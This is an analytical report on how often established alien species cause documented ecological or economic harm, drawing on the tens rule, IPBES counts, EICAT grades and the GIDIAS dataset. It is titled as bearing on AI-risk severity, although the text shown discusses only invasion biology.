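# How often established invasive species cause major harm, and what that suggests about the severity of AI risks

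## Invasion stages, kinds of harm and the fractions that can be measured

An alien species is one that lives in a region because people carried it beyond its natural range, on purpose or by accident. Many arrivals die out. Biologists call a species established if it breeds and sustains its own population in the new region. Most established alien species have no recorded harm, some do a little harm, and a few have wiped out native species or cost billions of dollars.

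The Eurasian tree sparrow is close to the harmless end. In 1870 people released about 20 of these birds, brought from Germany, in St. Louis, Missouri. The population took hold, and it still lives in farmland and suburbs in parts of Missouri, Illinois and Iowa. Audubon's *Eurasian Tree Sparrow*, a field-guide entry, puts its effect on native birds at probably little. (Its close relative the house sparrow, another import, pierces the eggs and kills the nestlings of other birds to take over their nest holes, as Rizzo (1996), in *Avian Aliens*, describes.)

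The brown tree snake is at the other end. It reached Guam, a US island in the western Pacific, around 1949, most likely as a stowaway in salvaged war material. It is slender and nocturnal, and it spread across the island over about two decades while few people noticed. It eliminated 13 of Guam's 22 native breeding bird species. Of the 12 forest species, 10 disappeared and the other two became very scarce. Savidge (1987), in *Extinction of an Island Forest Avifauna by an Introduced Snake*, tied the losses to the snake by showing that its range grew as the birds' ranges shrank, and that snakes raided bird-baited traps heavily where bird populations had declined but hardly at all where they were stable. The Guam flycatcher lived nowhere else, so Roy, Pauchard and colleagues (2023), in *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species*, list it as a global extinction.

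That summary comes from the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), through which governments commission and approve assessments of research on nature. Carbon Brief reported that 86 researchers from 49 countries reviewed some 13,000 references over four and a half years. Member governments approved the summary in September 2023. It is the main global source on how many alien species have established (more than 37,000) and how many of those are documented to cause harm (more than 3,500).

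### Four stages, and harm as a further question

*A proposed unified framework for biological invasions* (Blackburn, Pyšek and colleagues, 2011) merged a scheme that botanists used with one that zoologists used. The merged framework has four stages, with barriers that a species must cross to get through them. The IPBES glossary entry *invasion stages* follows it closely.

During transport, individuals cross the geographical barrier that had confined the species. During introduction, they get out of captivity or cultivation, a barrier that stowaways don't face. Establishment requires individuals to survive and reproduce, and the population must then sustain itself over several generations, since a small population can breed every year and still shrink. Spread requires the species to disperse from the first site and then survive and reproduce at each new one, where conditions tend to differ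 more from those at the first site the farther it goes.

A species can stall at any barrier, and it can reach different stages in different places. Blackburn and colleagues give the example of the budgerigar, a native of Australia. In Britain, escaped cage birds soon die. On Tresco, in the Isles of Scilly, a small free-flying flock bred between 1972 and 1975, but apparently only because people gave it food and shelter. In Florida, the birds spread quite widely and then declined for unknown reasons. "Established" therefore describes a population at a particular place and time, but a count of established species reduces this to one yes or no per species.

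Blackburn and colleagues deliberately left harm out of the four stages. A single fox that reached Garden Island, off Western Australia, had an impact there without there being a fox population. Other species establish and spread widely but seem benign, although Blackburn and colleagues add that in most such cases the lack of impact may only mean that evidence is missing. *Quantifying and Predicting the Spread of Established Non-Native Fishes in Peninsular Florida* (2025), by contrast, lists impacts as the last stage. This order misleadingly suggests that a species must spread before it causes harm.

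Ricciardi and Cohen tested roughly that idea in *The invasiveness of an introduced species does not predict its impact* (2007). They graded each introduced species from 0 (no demonstrable negative effect on native species) to 7 (declines of more than 80% in at least two native species in multiple regions) and compared the grades with how fast the species had spread. Across 67 plants, animals and seaweeds, the rank correlation with mean rate of spread was close to zero (−0.04). The correlation with the share of introductions that succeeded in establishing was also weak (0.10, for mammals, fishes, amphibians and reptiles together). The goldfish and a freshwater jellyfish have reached much of the world with no recorded substantial ecological effects, while an Asiatic clam that has hardly spread has had strong effects in San Francisco Bay.

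This result is limited because Ricciardi and Cohen graded each species by its worst record anywhere and counted only effects on native populations, not damage to habitats, food webs or local economies. *Are High-Impact Species Predictable?*, a study of naturalised grasses in northern Australia, looked at every affected sector and found that spread rate was one of two general predictors of serious impact, though it was not important in every sector and the researchers did not find it easy to interpret. Spread may well matter within a group of similar plants, but it is still a poor proxy for harm across species in general.

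### Two senses of "invasive"

Definitions of "invasive" differ on whether a species must do harm. Many ecologists follow *Naturalization and invasion of alien plants* (Richardson, Pyšek and colleagues, 2000) and call an established species invasive if it spreads, whether or not it does harm. Policy documents mostly reserve the word for species that do harm. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* (2020) lists the International Union for Conservation of Nature, the Convention on Biological Diversity and the World Trade Organization as using the word this way, and European Union and US federal rules also refer to harm.

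IPBES also includes harm in its definition of invasive species, which must have established, spread, and had a known negative impact on nature. This report uses "invasive" in that sense from here on, except where a study counts spread alone. Haubrock, Everts and colleagues (2025), in *The impacts of biological invasions*, argue for defining the term by spread, partly because many alien species have never been assessed for impact and partly because an invader's effects are hard to separate from those of pollution, habitat change or a warming climate.

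The tree sparrow could be invasive in one sense but not the other. *Eurasian tree sparrow*, an entry in an online catalogue of invasive organisms, notes that none of the catalogue's references lists the bird as invasive in North America. But *Range expansion by Passer montanus in North America* (Burnett, Roberts and colleagues, 2017) found that the centre of its range there was moving north by about 3.3 km a year. If that continues, an ecologist could fairly call the sparrow invasive because it is spreading, even if it has done no harm.

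Published rates of invasion and harm depend on whether "invasive" means spreading widely or causing harm. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 established species have spread widely, 100 have done some recorded harm, and 80 have done both. If "invasive" means having spread widely, 20% of established species are invasive, and 40% of those are harmful. If it means having done any recorded harm, 10% are invasive, and all of those are harmful by definition. Ricciardi and Cohen cite an estimate from Richardson and colleagues that as few as half of invasive plants are ecologically harmful, which makes sense only if "invasive" means spreading.

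### Harm to native species, to people and to budgets

Invasive species can cause different kinds of harm that can't be converted into one another. They can harm native species by eating them, competing with them, infecting them or changing the soil and water they depend on. They can harm people through disease, injury, lost food or lost livelihoods. They can also cost money, both through the damage they do and through what governments and landowners spend to control them. InvaCost, a public database, collects published figures for these costs.

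The brown tree snake causes all three kinds of harm. Besides killing birds, it has bitten sleeping infants on Guam, and by 2007 at least ten of them had needed ventilators or other life support. It also climbs into electrical equipment, which at that time caused a power cut somewhere on the island about every other day.

Few invaders have different kinds of impact that match so closely. Haubrock and colleagues warn that one kind of impact cannot be used as a proxy for another. For example, the dusky and marbled spinefoots, two fishes in the eastern Mediterranean, have grazed algal forests down to bare rock, but they also rank first in both volume and value in the catch of Cyprus. They would count as an ecological disaster but perhaps not as an economic one.

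Which species are counted therefore depends on the kind of harm considered. Under a strict reading of the IPBES definition, a crop pest with no recorded effect on nature is not an invasive species, however much it costs farmers. Even the sparrows of St. Louis seem a little less harmless when crops are considered. The Missouri Department of Conservation's *Eurasian Tree Sparrow* page notes that they became a frustration as they multiplied and fed on grain. Whether that amounts to harm depends on the threshold used, and Haubrock and colleagues doubt that anyone can set one without a value judgement.

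### The harmful share as a conditional probability

With a kind of harm and a level fixed, the question "how often do established species cause harm?" has a definite form. Let $E$ mean that a species has established and let $H$ be the worst harm on record for it. The harmful share at level $h$ is

$$P(H \ge h \mid E) \approx \frac{\text{established species with recorded harm of level } h \text{ or worse}}{\text{all established species}}$$

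The bar in $P(H \ge h \mid E)$ reads "given". The share takes establishment for granted and leaves out every species that died in a ship's hold or failed to breed. To get the chance that a newly released species will establish and then do harm, one has to multiply by the chance that it establishes at all. If one release in ten succeeds and 1% of established species reach level $h$, that chance is one in a thousand. (The Garden Island fox, which did its harm without establishing, falls outside the sum.)

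The table uses invented numbers for an imaginary country with a mainland and some islands, where 1,000 alien species have established. Of these, 900 live on the mainland and 200 on the islands, so 100 live on both. Researchers have looked for harm from only 250 of the 1,000. The island and mainland columns each count only harm done in that part of the country.

| Recorded harm at least this bad | Species | Share of all 1,000 | Share of the 250 studied | Share of the 200 on islands | Share of the 900 on the mainland |
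|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any harm | 100 | 10% | 40% | 20% (40 species) | 8% (72) |
| Decline of a native population | 40 | 4% | 16% | 10% (20) | 3% (27) |
| Loss of a native species from a place | 10 | 1% | 4% | 4% (8) | 0.3% (3) |
| Loss of a native species from the world | 2 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1% (2) | 0% (0) |

The share in the third column falls from 10% to 0.2% as the threshold for harm rises, so a harmful share quoted without its threshold could be either number.

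The choice of denominator affects the result nearly as much. Dividing by all 1,000 species treats the 750 that nobody has studied as harmless. Dividing by the 250 studied species assumes that the unstudied ones are harmful equally often, which probably overestimates the harm, because conspicuous species attract research. If the unstudied species are harmful less often than the studied ones, the true share of species that do any harm in this country is between 10% and 40%, and the range can't be narrowed further from the table. A third possible denominator is the 100 species with any recorded harm. One in ten of these has eliminated a native species from a place, but this is the chance of severe harm given some harm, which is ten times the chance of severe harm given establishment.

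The rate of harm also varies by region. Established species on islands are about twelve times as likely as those on the mainland to cause the local loss of a native species, so the national figure of 1% isn't accurate for either group.

A related choice is whether to count species or populations. Roy and colleagues give the example of the sea walnut, a comb jelly that contributed to the collapse of anchovy stocks in the Black Sea by eating the zooplankton on which anchovies feed. It has not done the same in the Mediterranean, the Baltic or the North Sea. The sea walnut is therefore one harmful invader out of one if each species is graded by its worst record, but one out of four if each sea is counted separately. Grading by the worst record, as Ricciardi and Cohen did, shows whether a species can do serious harm somewhere. Estimating what it will do in the next sea it reaches requires the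 count by population, which is lower and much harder to obtain.

### How often and how large

A harmful share measures how many species pass a threshold of harm, but not how far past it they go. If the threshold is "loss of a native species from a place", the brown tree snake, which caused the loss of 13 bird species, counts the same as an invader that eliminated one snail species from one pond.

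The share of established species that have caused any cost doesn't show how large the costs are. Two countries could each have 1,000 established species, ten of which have caused any cost, so that the costly share is 1% in both. If each of the ten costs 1 million dollars in the first country, the average cost per established species is 10,000 dollars. If nine cost 1 million and the tenth costs 1 billion in the second country, the average is just over 1 million, almost all of it from one species. Real invasion costs look more like the second country's. They are heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, very large values make up much of the total.

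Estimating the expected damage from a newly established species therefore requires both the share of established species that do harm and the average harm among those that do. The share is easier to estimate because it only requires counting species. The average can depend on whether the sample includes a single species that costs a billion.

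## The share of established species that do any documented harm

For decades, the standard estimate was that one in ten established species causes trouble. The figure comes from the tens rule, which the ecologist Mark Williamson and his colleague K. C. Brown proposed in a 1986 analysis of British invasions. According to the rule, about 10% of the species that people carry to a new region escape or are released, about 10% of those establish, and about 10% of the established species become pests. Williamson's 1996 book *Biological Invasions* suggested a range of 5% to 20% for each figure.

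Together, the last two steps imply that one introduced species in 100 becomes a pest. The range for each step is 5% to 20%, so the share could be as low as one in 400 or as high as one in 25.

The rule was based on little evidence. The original analysis focused on small groups of plant species in Great Britain and Australia, according to *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems* (Pfadenhauer and Bradley, 2024). No theory predicted 10% either. Jonathan Jeschke and Petr Pyšek, who wrote the chapter on the rule in *Invasion Biology* (Jeschke and Heger, 2018), think the number simply expressed the idea that most alien species fail or have no significant impact. Even so, the tens rule was the seventh best known of 33 hypotheses about invasions in a survey of more than 350 experts. Models of whether border controls are worth their cost also require such a number, and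 their results are sensitive to it.

Some researchers took the last step of the tens rule to mean that 10% of established species become pests, and others took it to mean that 10% spread. Jeschke and Pyšek therefore split the rule in two. Their "invasion tens rule" covers release, establishment and spread. Their "impact tens rule" is that about 10% of established species do significant harm to nature, the economy or human health. Researchers have tested the impact rule far less often than the invasion rule.

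### Vertebrates, and the failures nobody wrote down

Jeschke and Strayer (2005), in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, counted how many of all the freshwater fishes, mammals and birds native to either continent had been introduced to the other, had established there and had then spread. People had introduced only about 5% of these species. About half of the introduced species established, and about half of the established species spread. About one introduced species in four therefore spread, whereas the tens rule predicts one in 100. European species did not clearly do better in North America than North American species did in Europe.

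Worldwide figures for mammals and birds are also far above 10%. In *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds*, Jeschke (2008) found that 79% of introduced mammals and 50% of introduced birds had established. Among the established species, 63% of mammals and 34% of birds had become invasive, meaning that they had spread.

Williamson was among those who thought such rates were too high. In *Overestimation of establishment success of non-native birds in Hawaii and Britain*, Rodriguez-Cabal, Williamson and Simberloff (2012) compared records of birds in both places with the data in an earlier study. They concluded that published rates are inflated because many failed introductions are never reported and because species that become invasive get more attention than those that don't.

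Unpublished failures can make the establishment rate look much higher than it is. Suppose people release 100 bird species on an island and 10 establish, but only 20 of the 90 failures are published. A researcher working from the literature would count 10 successes in 30 attempts and report a rate of 33%, when the true rate is 10%.

Unrecorded failed introductions distort the establishment rate most. Jeschke and Pyšek accept that data on failures are hard to find and add that they are usually best for mammals and birds, so establishment rates for insects or fungi are presumably less reliable. Failed introductions don't affect the harmful share, which counts only established species. But that share can look too high if established species are missing from the lists, and a small population in one valley is easier to overlook than one that has spread across a country.

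### Tests that measured harm

*Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining* (Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues, 2012) collected 74 tests of the tens rule. A test counted as supporting the rule if the measured rate was between 5% and 20%, and as contradicting it if the rate was above 25%. Only 28% of the tests supported the rule, and it fitted vertebrates worst. However, 50 of the 74 tests were about establishment. Only 17 covered what species did after establishing, and these did not separate spreading from becoming a pest.

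In their 2018 chapter, Jeschke and Pyšek averaged the results of 102 tests from 65 publications, treating spread and harm separately. Over 30% of established species spread substantially, and about one in four did significant harm. The share that did significant harm was 18% among plants and above 30% among both invertebrates and vertebrates.

Those group figures rest on six tests for plants, four for invertebrates and six for vertebrates, and the studies differed in what they counted as significant. The averages also don't fit together well. The chapter found that a little over 40% of introduced species establish. If a quarter of those do harm, about 10% of introduced species should be harmful, but the tests that measured this directly averaged 16%. The tests covered different species in different places, so the averages needn't agree, though the mismatch gives some idea of how rough the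 one-in-four figure is. Jeschke and Pyšek proposed replacing the invasion tens rule with 50% per step for vertebrates and 25% for other organisms. They offered no replacement for the impact tens rule because they thought there was too little evidence.

Pfadenhauer and Bradley ran a much larger test for plants, using a database of 9,501 established and 2,924 invasive species. They defined the invasion rate as the percentage of established species with negative impacts. The two groups seem to be separate, since their research centre gives the total as more than 12,000 species. If so, about 24% of the plants in the database are harmful somewhere.

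The rate was much higher for larger areas, averaging 17% for countries and 25% for continents. We would expect this if harm is patchy, because a plant that does harm in one country out of five still counts as harmful for the whole continent. Jeschke and Pyšek make a similar point about establishment, noting that a species introduced repeatedly to both Liechtenstein and the United States is more likely to find somewhere suitable in the United States. Rates also tend to rise over time, because a species recorded as successful or harmful usually stays on the record.

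Pfadenhauer and Bradley also found higher rates on islands than on mainlands at both scales, and higher rates in the tropics, although ecologists often regard tropical ecosystems as resistant to invasion. Across well-sampled environments (those with at least 2,000 recorded alien species), the rate ranged from 7.2% to 33.8%. NE CASC's *Revisiting the "Tens Rule"* (2024), a summary from the US climate adaptation centre where Pfadenhauer and Bradley are team members, puts tropical islands at the top of that range and some mainlands at the bottom. The north-eastern states and Canadian provinces averaged 11.1%, so the tens rule still works there. The summary suggests a "twenties rule" for the world as a whole.

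Jeschke's earlier study of mammals and birds found no significant link between invasion success and the size of the island or continent. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because they concern different organisms and different outcomes. Animals may spread no more easily on islands than on mainlands, even if plants do more harm on islands.

### The IPBES count

The IPBES assessment covers all kinds of organism. The totals that Roy and colleagues report, over 3,500 harmful species out of more than 37,000 established, give a harmful share of 9.5%. The share varies a lot between groups:

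| Group | Species with documented harm | Share of established species | Number established that this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 1,061 | 6% | about 17,700 |
| Invertebrates | 1,852 | 22% | about 8,400 |
| Vertebrates | 461 | 14% | about 3,300 |
| Microbes | 141 | 11% | about 1,300 |
| All four | 3,515 | 11.5% | about 30,700 |

The last column is the number of harmful species divided by the percentage, and its total is well short of the headline total of 37,000. Rounding can't explain the gap, because even if every percentage had been rounded up as far as possible, the total would be only about 32,700. The data behind the group percentages may have left out some established species. The overall share is 9.5% with the headline total and about 11.5% with the group figures, so the estimate should be no more precise than "roughly one in ten".

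All these invasive species have harmed nature, since the IPBES definition requires it. About 16% are also recorded as damaging what people get from nature, such as food and fibre, and about 7% as damaging people's quality of life, which includes health and livelihoods. These are about 1.5% and 0.7% of all established species. The figures leave out species that harm only people, and they don't measure financial costs, which are recorded separately.

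### Agreement with the tens rule

The global share of 9.5% is close to the 10% in Williamson's rule, but that may well be a coincidence. His rule is about how many established species spread, and researchers who measured this got rates well above 10%. The IPBES figure counts species with documented harm. Ricciardi and Cohen found that how fast a species spreads has almost no relation to how much ecological harm it does, so the IPBES figure doesn't support a rule about spreading.

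Reading the tens rule as a claim about pests helps only a little, because the rule came from data on individual countries, while the IPBES count includes any species that has done harm anywhere in the world. Pfadenhauer and Bradley's rates rose with area, so a global share of 9.5% would suggest a lower share in a typical country.

The overall share also depends on the mix of organisms. Plants make up well over half of the established species in the table and have by far the lowest share with documented harm. The share for the other three groups combined is 19%, near the top of Williamson's range. If people had moved fewer garden plants around the world but the same number of insects, the overall share would not have been near 10%.

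The 9.5% includes only species whose harm researchers have studied and published so far, so it could rise above Williamson's range without any species changing its behaviour. With 37,000 established species, that would happen once more than 7,400 had documented harm.

### Why the count could be too low or too high

Roy and colleagues think the number of invasive species is probably an underestimate. Simberloff, Bortolus and colleagues (2024) report in *Systematic and persistent bias against invasion science* that most alien species have never been assessed for impacts of any kind. If researchers had properly assessed only half of the 37,000, the share with documented harm among those assessed would be 19%. Nobody knows the real fraction, and it surely differs by region. Africa accounts for 7% of the impacts in the IPBES data, against 34% for the Americas and 31% for Europe and Central Asia.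 Some of that difference may be real, but much of it probably reflects where ecologists work.

New arrivals also lower the share. Researchers record about 200 new alien species a year, and each one that establishes counts toward the total of established species before anyone has had much chance to study it.

Simberloff and colleagues give several reasons why estimates of the harmful share have kept rising. Ecologists have studied more species in detail, and some that seemed innocuous turned out to be harmful. Early research dealt with obvious harm, such as predators attacking seabirds on islands or zebra mussels smothering native mussels. Other effects are much harder to notice. A plant that fixes nitrogen, for example, fertilises the soil around it, but an ecologist has to suspect this to think of measuring it. Some populations also stay small for a long time and then expand abruptly, so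 a species can look harmless for years.

Biologists have mistaken some alien species for natives. Smooth cordgrass, which reshapes the shores it grows on, is alien along the entire Atlantic coast of South America, but researchers recognised this only recently. Adding a misidentified species to the count raises the harmful share if the species does harm and lowers it if it doesn't. The same applies to the vast number of alien species that go unreported in the oceans. If most of those are harmless, the true share could be below 9.5%.

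A more obvious reason to think the count is too high is that the bar for harm is low. IPBES lists a species if there is evidence that it has had a negative impact on nature. Most of the negative effects on native species in the assessment are on the growth, survival or reproduction of individuals, which can cause a population to decline or disappear but don't always do so. A weed that stunts native seedlings in one meadow counts the same as the brown tree snake. The share of species that do severe ecological harm, by eliminating a native species locally or globally, is much smaller.

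The list also classifies each species by its worst record in any location, so the sea walnut counts as harmful because of the damage it did in the Black Sea, even if it has not done similar damage in the Baltic.

Plants are the largest group of alien species, and two recent global datasets differ by a factor of four on the share of established plants that do documented harm. Roy and colleagues put the share at 6%, while Pfadenhauer and Bradley's database gives about 24%. Most of the gap comes from the number of harmful plants, which is 1,061 in the first and 2,924 in the second. Dividing the larger count by the 17,700 established plants that the IPBES figures imply still gives about 17%.

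### The dispute over bias

Some critics think the whole field leans towards finding harm. In *Don't judge species on their origins* (2011), Mark Davis and 18 other ecologists argued that conservationists should judge species by their effects and not by where they came from. One of their examples was tamarisk, an Old World shrub that US agencies have spent decades trying to remove from south-western rivers, although an endangered native bird, the southwestern willow flycatcher, nests in it. The philosopher Mark Sagoff has argued that ecologists often treat a change in an ecosystem as damage because an alien species caused it, and so count evidence of change as evidence of harm.

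Sagoff's complaint has some force against a count with such a low threshold. In the IPBES data, invaders most often harm native species by changing the properties of ecosystems, such as soil and water, which accounts for 27% of cases. Whether richer soil counts as harm depends on which plants people want to grow there. The complaint has much less force for the Guam flycatcher, whose extinction is a harm on any view.

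Critics also say that the field ignores benefits. Roy and colleagues acknowledge them, classifying nearly 80% of the documented impacts on what people get from nature as negative and about a fifth as not. But they hold that benefits "do not mitigate or undo" the negative impacts, so a species with both stays on the list. Sitka spruce, for example, is a major timber tree in north-western Europe, but it counts as invasive because it severely alters coastal heaths and bogs. This is the right way to count the species that do any harm, but it means we can't tell from the count whether an average invader leaves people better or worse off.

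Pereyra and colleagues, in *Systematic and persistent bias against introduced species* (2024), scored the introduction sections of 300 papers on the ecological effects of alien species. They judged that 66% presented alien species only as a conservation problem, 33% treated them neutrally and 1% presented them as an opportunity. The pattern was similar across organisms, habitats and regions. They concluded that the field is biased, treats all introduced species as invasive and stifles dissent.

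Simberloff and colleagues replied that a paper's introduction naturally dwells on possible damage because it has to explain why the study is worth doing, and that discussion sections are often more nuanced. The scores also depended on the judgement of two of the critics, or three when those two disagreed. Ecologists have long distinguished invasive species from other alien species, and early researchers in the field believed that very few alien species cause problems. On this account, the estimates rose because more evidence accumulated.

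This is a good answer to the survey, because how a paper opens is weak evidence about whether its measurements are right. The reply is less convincing when it treats the IPBES finding that 85% of documented impacts were negative as decisive. Researchers choose which species and effects to study, and if they mostly look for damage, their collected results will mostly show damage. A better test would be to pick established species at random and look equally hard for good and bad effects in each.

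Simberloff and colleagues also mistake a rate of spread for a rate of harm. They write that the fraction of alien species that leads to harm far exceeds 1%, and they cite Jeschke and Pyšek for a recent rough estimate of 50% for vertebrates. But that 50% is the chance that a vertebrate passes any given step of the invasion process, the last of which is spread. In their chapter, Jeschke and Pyšek found that more than 30% of established vertebrates cause harm, based on six tests.

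Their main argument for caution doesn't depend on a high rate of harm. They compare alien species to actinic keratoses, rough patches of skin that occasionally turn into cancer. By one estimate only 0.6% do so in a year, and more than half are thought to clear up by themselves, yet most dermatologists treat them promptly because the cancer can kill. Davis and colleagues are like the few doctors who would rather wait and see. The case for prompt treatment depends on how bad the rare harm is and how much treatment costs, and it could hold even if the share of harmful species were well below 10%.

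## The share of invaders that do severe ecological harm

About one in ten established species has some documented harm, but fewer than one in a hundred is known to have eliminated a native species from a place. The evidence comes from the chapter of the IPBES assessment that deals with impacts. Bacher, Galil and colleagues, in *Impacts of Invasive Alien Species on Nature, Nature's Contributions to People*, found 218 invasive species that had caused 1,215 documented local extinctions between them. (A few invaders have gone further and wiped out a species everywhere.)

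The 218 species that have caused a local extinction are about 6% of the 3,515 invasive species and 0.6% of the 37,000 established species. The chapter uses a smaller total of 32,146 established species, which raises the second share to 0.7%. The smaller total is also why the group percentages in the IPBES summary don't fit the total of 37,000.

### Grades of harm

The Environmental Impact Classification for Alien Taxa (EICAT) has five grades: minimal concern (no measurable harm to native individuals), minor (native individuals do worse but their population does not decline), moderate (a native population declines), major (a native species disappears locally but could return naturally) and massive (a native species disappears locally and could not return naturally, or goes extinct worldwide). Assessors grade each alien species by its worst documented impact, or class it as data deficient if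 there is too little evidence.

Blackburn, Essl and colleagues, in *A Unified Classification of Alien Species*, proposed the scale in 2014, and the International Union for Conservation of Nature later adopted it. The IPBES authors used its levels for harm to native species, so their counts show roughly how invaders of all kinds are distributed across it:

| Documented effect | Species | Share of the 3,515 invasive species | Share of the 37,000 established species |
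|---|---|---|---|
| Any impact | 3,515 | 100% | 9.5% |
| Negative effect on a native species | 1,623 | 46% | 4.4% |
| Decline of a native population | 766 | 22% | 2.1% |
| Local extinction of a native species | 218 | 6% | 0.6% |

If the 766 species don't include the 218, then 984 species, or 2.7% of established species, have caused a decline or worse. Depending on that overlap, between 640 and 860 species have harmed native individuals without any documented effect on a population. Of the 1,623 invaders known to have harmed a native species, about 13% have eliminated a native species from an area.

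The figure in the second row is surprisingly low. Under the IPBES definition, every invasive species has harmed nature, yet fewer than half of the 3,515 have a documented negative effect on a native species. Many of the others have changed soil or water with no documented benefit or harm to native species, and some are listed because of their effects on people. The 9.5% is therefore a looser measure of harm to nature than the definition implies, and 4.4% is the better figure for documented harm to native species.

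Blackburn, Essl and colleagues call the difference between "no known impacts" and "insufficient evidence" crucial, but no one has sorted the roughly 33,500 established species without a documented impact into these two groups. The share of all established species with too little evidence for a grade is therefore unknown, though it is probably a majority.

### Animals, plants and islands

Invertebrates are the most likely to do some documented harm, at 22% of established species compared with 14% for vertebrates. But vertebrates caused the most local extinctions, 619 of the 1,215, compared with 394 for invertebrates, 187 for plants and 15 for microbes. That is about 19 local extinctions for every 100 established vertebrate species, 5 for every 100 invertebrate species and 1 for every 100 species of plants or microbes.

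A vertebrate is only about two and a half times as likely as a plant to do any documented harm, but vertebrates have caused about 20 times as many local extinctions per established species. One cat or rat species can account for many extinctions, so the second ratio doesn't compare the shares of species that cause them. Plants more often reduce native populations without eliminating them. The figure for microbes is the least reliable because researchers have studied microbes least.

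Vertebrates caused 64% of the local extinctions on land but only 17% in the sea, where invertebrates caused 48% and plants (here including seaweeds) caused 35%.

Islands account for about a fifth of all the impact reports but for 445 (37%) of the local extinctions. Local extinctions make up 9.2% of the reports from islands and 4.0% of those from elsewhere. The proportion of reports that describe a negative effect does not clearly differ between islands and other places, but the harm reported on islands is more often severe.

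### Why the shares are minimum estimates

Like the share with any documented harm, the 6% and 0.6% figures leave out harm that nobody has studied. Local extinctions are especially easy to miss because someone has to have recorded the native species before it vanished, and written accounts of invaders' impacts were rare until the twentieth century. Polynesian settlers carried the Pacific rat across Oceania long before that, and researchers have only recently begun to reconstruct the resulting losses from ancient remains. Impacts and their causes are also harder to document under water, and there are no reports from the deep sea. About 95% of the sources are in English, so the count probably misses losses described in other languages.

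The figures may also overstate the harm from invaders, because IPBES did not collect data on how other pressures, such as climate change, added to an invader's effects. Hunting or deforestation may have contributed as much to some of the 1,215 losses as the invader did. But with tens of thousands of species unstudied, the undercount is probably the larger error.

The 0.6% figure for established species is a firmer minimum than the 6% figure for invasive species. Both would rise if researchers found that more of the species already listed as invasive had caused local extinctions. But new research also adds species to that list, and most of the additions are likely to be mild cases, since people tend to notice disasters first. If further work doubled the list to about 7,000 species and found 100 more that had eliminated a native species somewhere, the share of established species would rise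 to 0.9%, while the share of invasive species would fall to 4.5%.

### Severity by country

The records behind the IPBES chapter are now public as the Global Impacts Dataset of Invasive Alien Species (GIDIAS), described in a paper of the same name (Bacher, Ryan-Colton and colleagues, 2025). In 16 languages, 114 assessors searched scientific papers, theses, government reports, and indigenous and local knowledge for direct observations of impact, leaving out anything a source had only modelled or predicted. The search ended in April 2021. Merging 37 separate datasets and removing duplicates left 22,865 records covering 3,353 species in 172 countries.

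A record describes what one species did, or was found not to do, at one place and time. Assessors rated each negative impact on nature from 0 to 3, where 0 means no impact was found, 1 means individuals did worse, 2 means a population declined, and 3 means a local or global extinction. Level 3 combines EICAT's two highest grades, so it includes both losses that could reverse naturally and permanent ones.

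Counting either species or reports makes rich countries look the worst affected, partly because most of the research happens there.

Bacher, Pysek and Seebens (2026), in *Invasive species' environmental impacts are more severe in the Global South*, tried to get round this by measuring how bad the reported impacts are. For each country or other location, they calculated

$$\text{impact severity} = \frac{\text{recorded severe impacts}}{\text{all recorded impacts}}$$

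where the severe impacts include the local loss of native populations. A country with 200 reports and 10 severe impacts scores 5%, and so does a country with 20 reports and one severe impact. Severity turned out to be higher in the Global South, even though the Global North had more than twice as many reports.

A worse mix of species can't be the whole reason the South suffers more harm. Species that do environmental damage in both the North and the South do 50% more harm in the South, according to *Invasive species affect the Global South far more severely than previously thought* (2026), a press release from the lead author's university, the University of Fribourg.

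The study identifies weak governance and limited capacity to manage invasions as the main drivers. Its regression data include World Bank governance scores, a corruption index and ratings of each country's capacity to prevent and respond to invasions, along with income, population, climate, land area, human pressure on the landscape and whether the place is an island. Emerging economies with fast growth and poor governance did particularly badly. The study's explanation is that trade brings in new species faster than institutions learn to deal with them, whereas intensive management in the North keeps many invaders from causing as much harm as they otherwise would.

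This is plausible, but a comparison between countries can't prove it, because countries with weak governance differ from others in many ways, including which native species they still have.

The press release also goes too far in calling the measure free from research bias. Dividing by the number of reports removes the effect of how much research a country does only if severe and mild impacts are equally likely to be published. Suppose two countries each have 100 impacts, of which 5 are severe, so both have a true severity of 5%. Ecologists in the first country have plenty of funding and publish all 5 severe impacts and 75 of the mild ones, which gives a measured severity of 6%. Ecologists in the second have less money and concentrate on the most obvious harm, so they publish 4 severe impacts and 16 mild ones, which gives 20%.

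Comparing the same species in both regions doesn't solve this problem, because selective reporting could affect each species too. Surveying a random sample of invaded sites in both regions with the same methods would be a better check. Until someone does that, the finding is reasonable evidence that each invasion does more harm on average in the South, but weaker evidence of how much more.

If the explanation is right, it also affects the 0.6% figure. Blackburn, Essl and colleagues wanted assessors to judge an alien species' impact as it would be without management, but the published record mostly shows the impact under whatever management there was. Trapping, poisoning or digging up some alien species may have kept them from eliminating a native one.

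### Records and species

A country's severity score is a share of impact records, so it doesn't measure the share of the country's alien species that do severe harm. Most established species have no impact records and are therefore missing from the denominator. Studies that found no effect don't make up for this omission, because the assessors didn't search for them systematically.

Well-studied species are also counted many times. The IPBES chapter has 85 records of negative impacts on native species for the zebra mussel alone, and 143 records of positive impacts, many of them on invertebrates that benefit when the mussel filters the water.

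In a hypothetical country with 1,000 established species, ecologists have published ten mild impacts of one mussel and one impact for each of ten other species. Two of those ten species had severe impacts. Severe impacts are then 10% of the records (2 of 20), while severely harmful species are 18% of the species with records (2 of 11) and 0.2% of all established species. If the ecologists publish 20 more mild impacts of the mussel, the severe share of records drops to 5% and the other two shares stay the same.

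The gap is also large in the real data. Local extinctions are about 11% of the 10,822 negative impacts on nature documented in the IPBES report. If we read that 11% as the chance that an established species eliminates a native one, our estimate would be nearly twenty times the share of established species documented to have done so.

### One comb jelly in several seas

The sea walnut, *Mnemiopsis leidyi*, is a reason to doubt that harmfulness is a fixed property of a species. It is native to western Atlantic coastal waters and has spread to the Black, Caspian, Mediterranean, North and Baltic Seas. It contributed to the anchovy collapse in the Black Sea, where other plankton-eating fish also declined, along with their eggs and larvae.

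Fear of a repeat in the North and Baltic Seas prompted a series of studies. Some found that the sea walnut severely depressed nearby zooplankton, but later ones concluded that it put little or no direct pressure on the important zooplankton and did not threaten the eggs and larvae of cod, herring and sprat. For the Mediterranean, Bacher, Galil and colleagues cite only one study, which found significant differences in the zooplankton, so the evidence of safety is much weaker there than in the northern seas.

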